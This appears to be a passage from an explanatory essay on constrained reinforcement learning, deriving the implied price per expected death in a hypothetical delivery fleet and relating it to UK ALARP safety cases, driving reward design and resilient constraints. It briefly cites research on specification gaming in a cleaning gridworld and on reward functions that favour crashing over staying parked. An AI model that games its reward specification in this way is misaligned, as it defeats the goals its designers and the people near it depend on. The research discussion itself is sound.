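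Agents can also stop short of the frontier because they haven't finished learning. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), a run 125% longer than the original was still improving both reward and safety in one navigation task. If the fleet's agents at 0.10 ended £0.3m below the best available profit, the comparison with 0.20 would give a slope of £15m instead of £12m. A developer can check for this by training longer and seeing whether the slope changes.

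### How far apart the budgets should be

For a budget of 0.15, the obvious choice is to train just either side of it. The fleet earns £8.38m at 0.14 and £8.62m at 0.16, which gives £0.24m / 0.02, or £12m per death. But suppose each average profit has a standard error s of £0.1m. If the company knows the expected deaths accurately and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the price is

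$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{C_2-C_1}$$

where C₁ and C₂ are the expected deaths at the two budgets. That comes to about £7m.

| Budgets compared | Profits | Measured price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 and 0.16 | £8.38m and £8.62m | £12m | £7.1m |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | £7.90m and £9.10m | £12m | £1.4m |
| 0.05 and 0.25 | £2.90m and £9.25m | £31.8m | £0.7m |

With the narrowest gap, the 95% range runs from about −£2m to £26m. It includes both £6m and £20m, the regulator's prices for a DF of 3 and a DF of 10 with a VPF of £2m, so the company could not tell whether its implied price was above or below either one. In the middle row, the range is £9m to £15m. Getting the same precision from budgets of 0.14 and 0.16 would take 25 times as many runs.

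The estimate in the last row has the smallest margin of error, but it is wrong because the frontier bends at 0.10 and again at 0.20. Training a third group of agents at 0.15 would reveal the problem. The slope is £56m from 0.05 to 0.15 and £7.5m from 0.15 to 0.25, and on a concave frontier the true price lies between the two. If the slope below the budget were lower than the slope above it by more than the noise, some of the agents would not be on the frontier.

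Tracing the whole curve takes a lot of training. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) plots 200 policies for each of two versions of the cost signal and connects those on the frontier. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) needs less training because it uses a single policy that takes the threshold as an input, so a developer can request 0.10 or 0.20 without retraining. The main difficulty is keeping the policy safe at thresholds it wasn't trained on, so a developer would still have to measure the deaths.

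Some methods reverse the problem. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) minimises cost subject to a floor on reward. With a profit floor of £8.5m, the fleet's multiplier would be one-twelfth of an expected death per £1m. The price is the reciprocal, £12m per expected death, just as the NHS figure is the reciprocal of the health gained per pound.

### Prices in hand-written rewards

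Most work on learning to drive sets no budget that could be varied to measure a price. The designer instead writes a penalty for collisions into the reward, and that penalty also implies a rate of exchange. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) calculated the rates implied by published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation.

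"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" first compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions it tests score the crash higher than staying parked.

They then asked how safe a driver has to be before the reward function prefers driving to staying parked. If G is the total reward for a trip, the two are equally good at the success probability p that satisfies

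$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a successful trip scores 1, a crash scores −10 and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when the probability of success, p, is 10/11, so driving scores higher on average for any driver who completes more than ten trips per crash. If a completed trip earns £8, the reward function's implied price for a crash is £80.

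The published functions were not much better. Under the strictest of the nine, a policy would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16–17-year-olds in the United States. The comparison is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. The human figures start from collisions reported to the police, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, which shouldn't be judged by road standards. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it.

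Designers have a reason to keep penalties small, since a learner that crashes constantly under a realistic penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The second suggestion resembles the Lagrangian update of λ, except that the designer chooses the final penalty in advance.

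*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault, in which a car drives into a stationary obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. One of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalizes a collision by 10 and every tenth of a second by 0.1, so ten seconds of waiting brings the same penalty as a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues removed the penalty for running out of time and added a measure of risk before impact, and collision rates fell by 21% on average compared with the baseline rewards. They still tuned the weight on collisions by experiment.

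Designing rewards by trial and error seems to be normal practice. Eight of the papers' authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. These designers were choosing behaviour and accepting whatever price produced it, much as a developer who sets a budget does, even though a hand-written penalty looks like a stated price.

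Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit of reward. Designers could then add up fuel, delay and injury without inventing weights, and for deaths they could use an official figure, such as the $11.6m that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020. The researchers knew of no driving system trained this way. A company could not simply give the result to a British regulator, because the reward would count gains and losses to everyone affected, whereas HSE counts only the duty-holder's costs. The reward also has no disproportion factor, so at a VPF of £2m the delivery company would run Fast.

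Their parked-car test also works on a measured price. At £12m per expected death, a fleet that earns £9.1m a year is worth running until it causes about 0.76 expected deaths a year, nearly four times as many as Medium causes. If directors find that figure shocking, they probably think £12m is too low.

### A stated price with a limit on top

A developer who wants a price that somebody has defended can write it into the objective and keep the limit as well:

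$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-P\,J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Here P is the stated price. The multiplier on the limit, μ, is now only the price needed on top of P to meet the limit. Away from corners, μ = max(λ* − P, 0), where λ* is the multiplier for the same limit without a stated price. The table uses P = £6m for the fleet.

| Limit | Expected deaths, limit only | Expected deaths, £6m price and limit | Multiplier μ |
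|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | £0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | £0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | £6m |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | £94m |

In the first two rows, the price reduces risk where the limit is too loose to do so. At 0.15 the fleet behaves as before and the full rate is still £12m, but the company can now see that £6m comes from a price it can defend and £6m from the limit. The directors need a separate reason for the second £6m, such as keeping customers' trust. If better route planning then cuts the cost of moving from Medium to Slow to £5m per death avoided, the price alone is enough to move the fleet to 0.10, and μ drops to zero.

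The limit matters because a price alone does not guarantee any particular level of risk. Ramirez and colleagues report that fixed penalties either left a constraint violated or over-satisfied it and reduced accuracy, while an adjustable multiplier reached the target. They point out that a fixed penalty is a multiplier with a step size of zero. In the combined design, P is fixed in this way and μ can change. British practice is similar, with the bar on intolerable risk as the limit.

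*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) sets the multiplier by hand. It proves that, for its cleaning task, a hard cap on the cost signal would guarantee a certain level of true performance, but it leaves enforcing the cap to future work.

### Limits that give way at a stated cost

A developer may be unsure whether the limit itself is sensible. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training relax a limit by an amount u, at a cost h(u) that the developer states beforehand. Relaxation continues until the next unit costs as much as it gains:

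$$h'(u^*)=\lambda^*(d+u^*)$$

The right-hand side is the multiplier at the relaxed limit. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) extend this balance to agents that act over time and prove that two training algorithms converge to it. They write that the stated cost "establishes a price for relaxing nominal constraints".

Suppose the delivery company starts from a limit of 0.15 and sets h(u) to 200u², in millions of pounds, so that h′(u) is 400u. The multiplier is £12m for limits between 0.10 and 0.20, and 400u reaches 12 when u is 0.03, so the limit settles at 0.18. The company gains £0.36m in profit and counts £0.18m against that gain for relaxing the limit. If route planning cuts the multiplier to £5m, the limit settles at about 0.163, and the fleet is safer because reducing risk costs the company less profit.

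The method can also relax a limit that no policy can meet. With the same h, it raises a limit of 0.04 to 0.10, where the fleet runs Slow every day. The marginal cost of relaxation there is £24m, which is within the range of multipliers consistent with that corner solution.

In training, u rises while λ is above h′(u) and falls while λ is below it, and λ responds to the excess over the relaxed limit. Hounie and colleagues show that familiar methods are special or limiting cases. If h is linear with slope P, the marginal cost of relaxation is always P, and the method behaves like a fixed penalty as long as the original limit binds. If any relaxation has infinite cost, the limit is rigid. A curve between these cases gives a price that rises as the agent moves further past its original limit. This is close to the schedule of marginal benefits that Weitzman's planner needs and that a budget omits.

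*Everywhere Learning* (2026) connects this to the ceilings that software puts on multipliers. Capping the multiplier is equivalent to letting the constraint slip at a charge equal to the cap. For one budget and a cap of γ, the agent in effect maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\gamma\,\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

A developer who sets a ceiling to keep training stable has therefore stated a price for breaking the limit, perhaps without noticing.

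The choice of h still needs to be justified, and the simplest choices can be hard to defend. A pure quadratic has zero slope at the original limit, so the first small relaxation is free and any limit with a positive multiplier will be relaxed. The delivery company could instead use 6u + 200u², whose slope starts at the regulator's £6m and rises as the limit is relaxed. The limit would then settle at 0.165. Ding and colleagues also allow the limit to tighten, with a credit for doing so, which would suit a company whose limit had turned out to be too loose. Neither version suits a limit that marks where risk becomes intolerable, because the law does not let a company pay to exceed it.

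### Using the figure in an ALARP case

A measured price can support one claim in an ALARP case, that the next reduction in risk from driving differently would cost too much. At a limit of 0.15, the fleet's price of £12m supports stopping there if the disproportion factor is 3, but the company has to do more if the factor is 10.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, which show where an implied price belongs. In these templates, evidence supports a claim only through an argument, and a "side claim" has to justify each step. For the fleet, one side claim would be that the cost signal counts every relevant death. The templates also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to believe the opposite. Unfinished training would be a reason to doubt the £12m. The £4m sensor is a more serious defeater. It is a cheaper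 way to reduce risk, so it defeats the claim that the company has done enough, even if the £12m is right.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, by Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom are affiliated with HSE, is the most direct treatment of ALARP for learned systems. They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs across the situations it will meet, and express it in pounds. Their example is a classifier that looks for faults in X-ray images of welds. An inspector costs £350 per image. The alternatives are to let the model decide everything, or to send an inspector only the welds in which the model sees a serious fault.

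For a sound weld, the mixed approach costs about £44 and full inspection costs £350. For a cracked weld, the mixed approach costs more, £3,441 against £1,350, because the model sometimes passes cracked welds as sound, as it did with 2 of 64 in testing. If the three types of fault are equally common, the mixed approach is cheaper when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. This assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which favours full inspection.

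The example stops at break-even and applies no disproportion factor, but UK law requires more than break-even. If all the extra cost of the mixed approach on faulty welds were harm to people, and the factor were 3, the company could give up full inspection only when more than about 94% of welds were sound. A safety case that uses this method needs to include the factor.

Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate how much further testing is worth. For 100 images of one type of fault, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no likely finding would change which approach is best. The delivery company can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop measuring. With a standard error of £7m, its £12m estimate is less than one standard error above £6m, so more runs could easily change the decision. With a standard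 error of £1.4m, the estimate is more than four standard errors above £6m, and the company would do better to spend the money on accident records, which could still halve the price.

Their advice to safety auditors covers much that a slope cannot provide. The duty-holder should document how the model's outputs lead to decisions, look for ways the model could fail, and assign responsibility for developing, checking and monitoring it. They take the last point from banking. Sophisticated calculations had given false assurance in the 2008 crisis, and regulators then made boards accountable for models. For the fleet, this means a named person should approve the limit and the DF, and somebody outside the development team should repeat the measurement. The figure still can't show that the company follows good practice or that the people near its routes face a tolerable risk.

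Di Francesco and colleagues want companies to review the safety case whenever monitoring, retraining or a change in operations undermines its assumptions. If the case relies on a measured price, improvements such as better route planning also call for a review, because they can make the next reduction in risk cheap enough for the law to require it.
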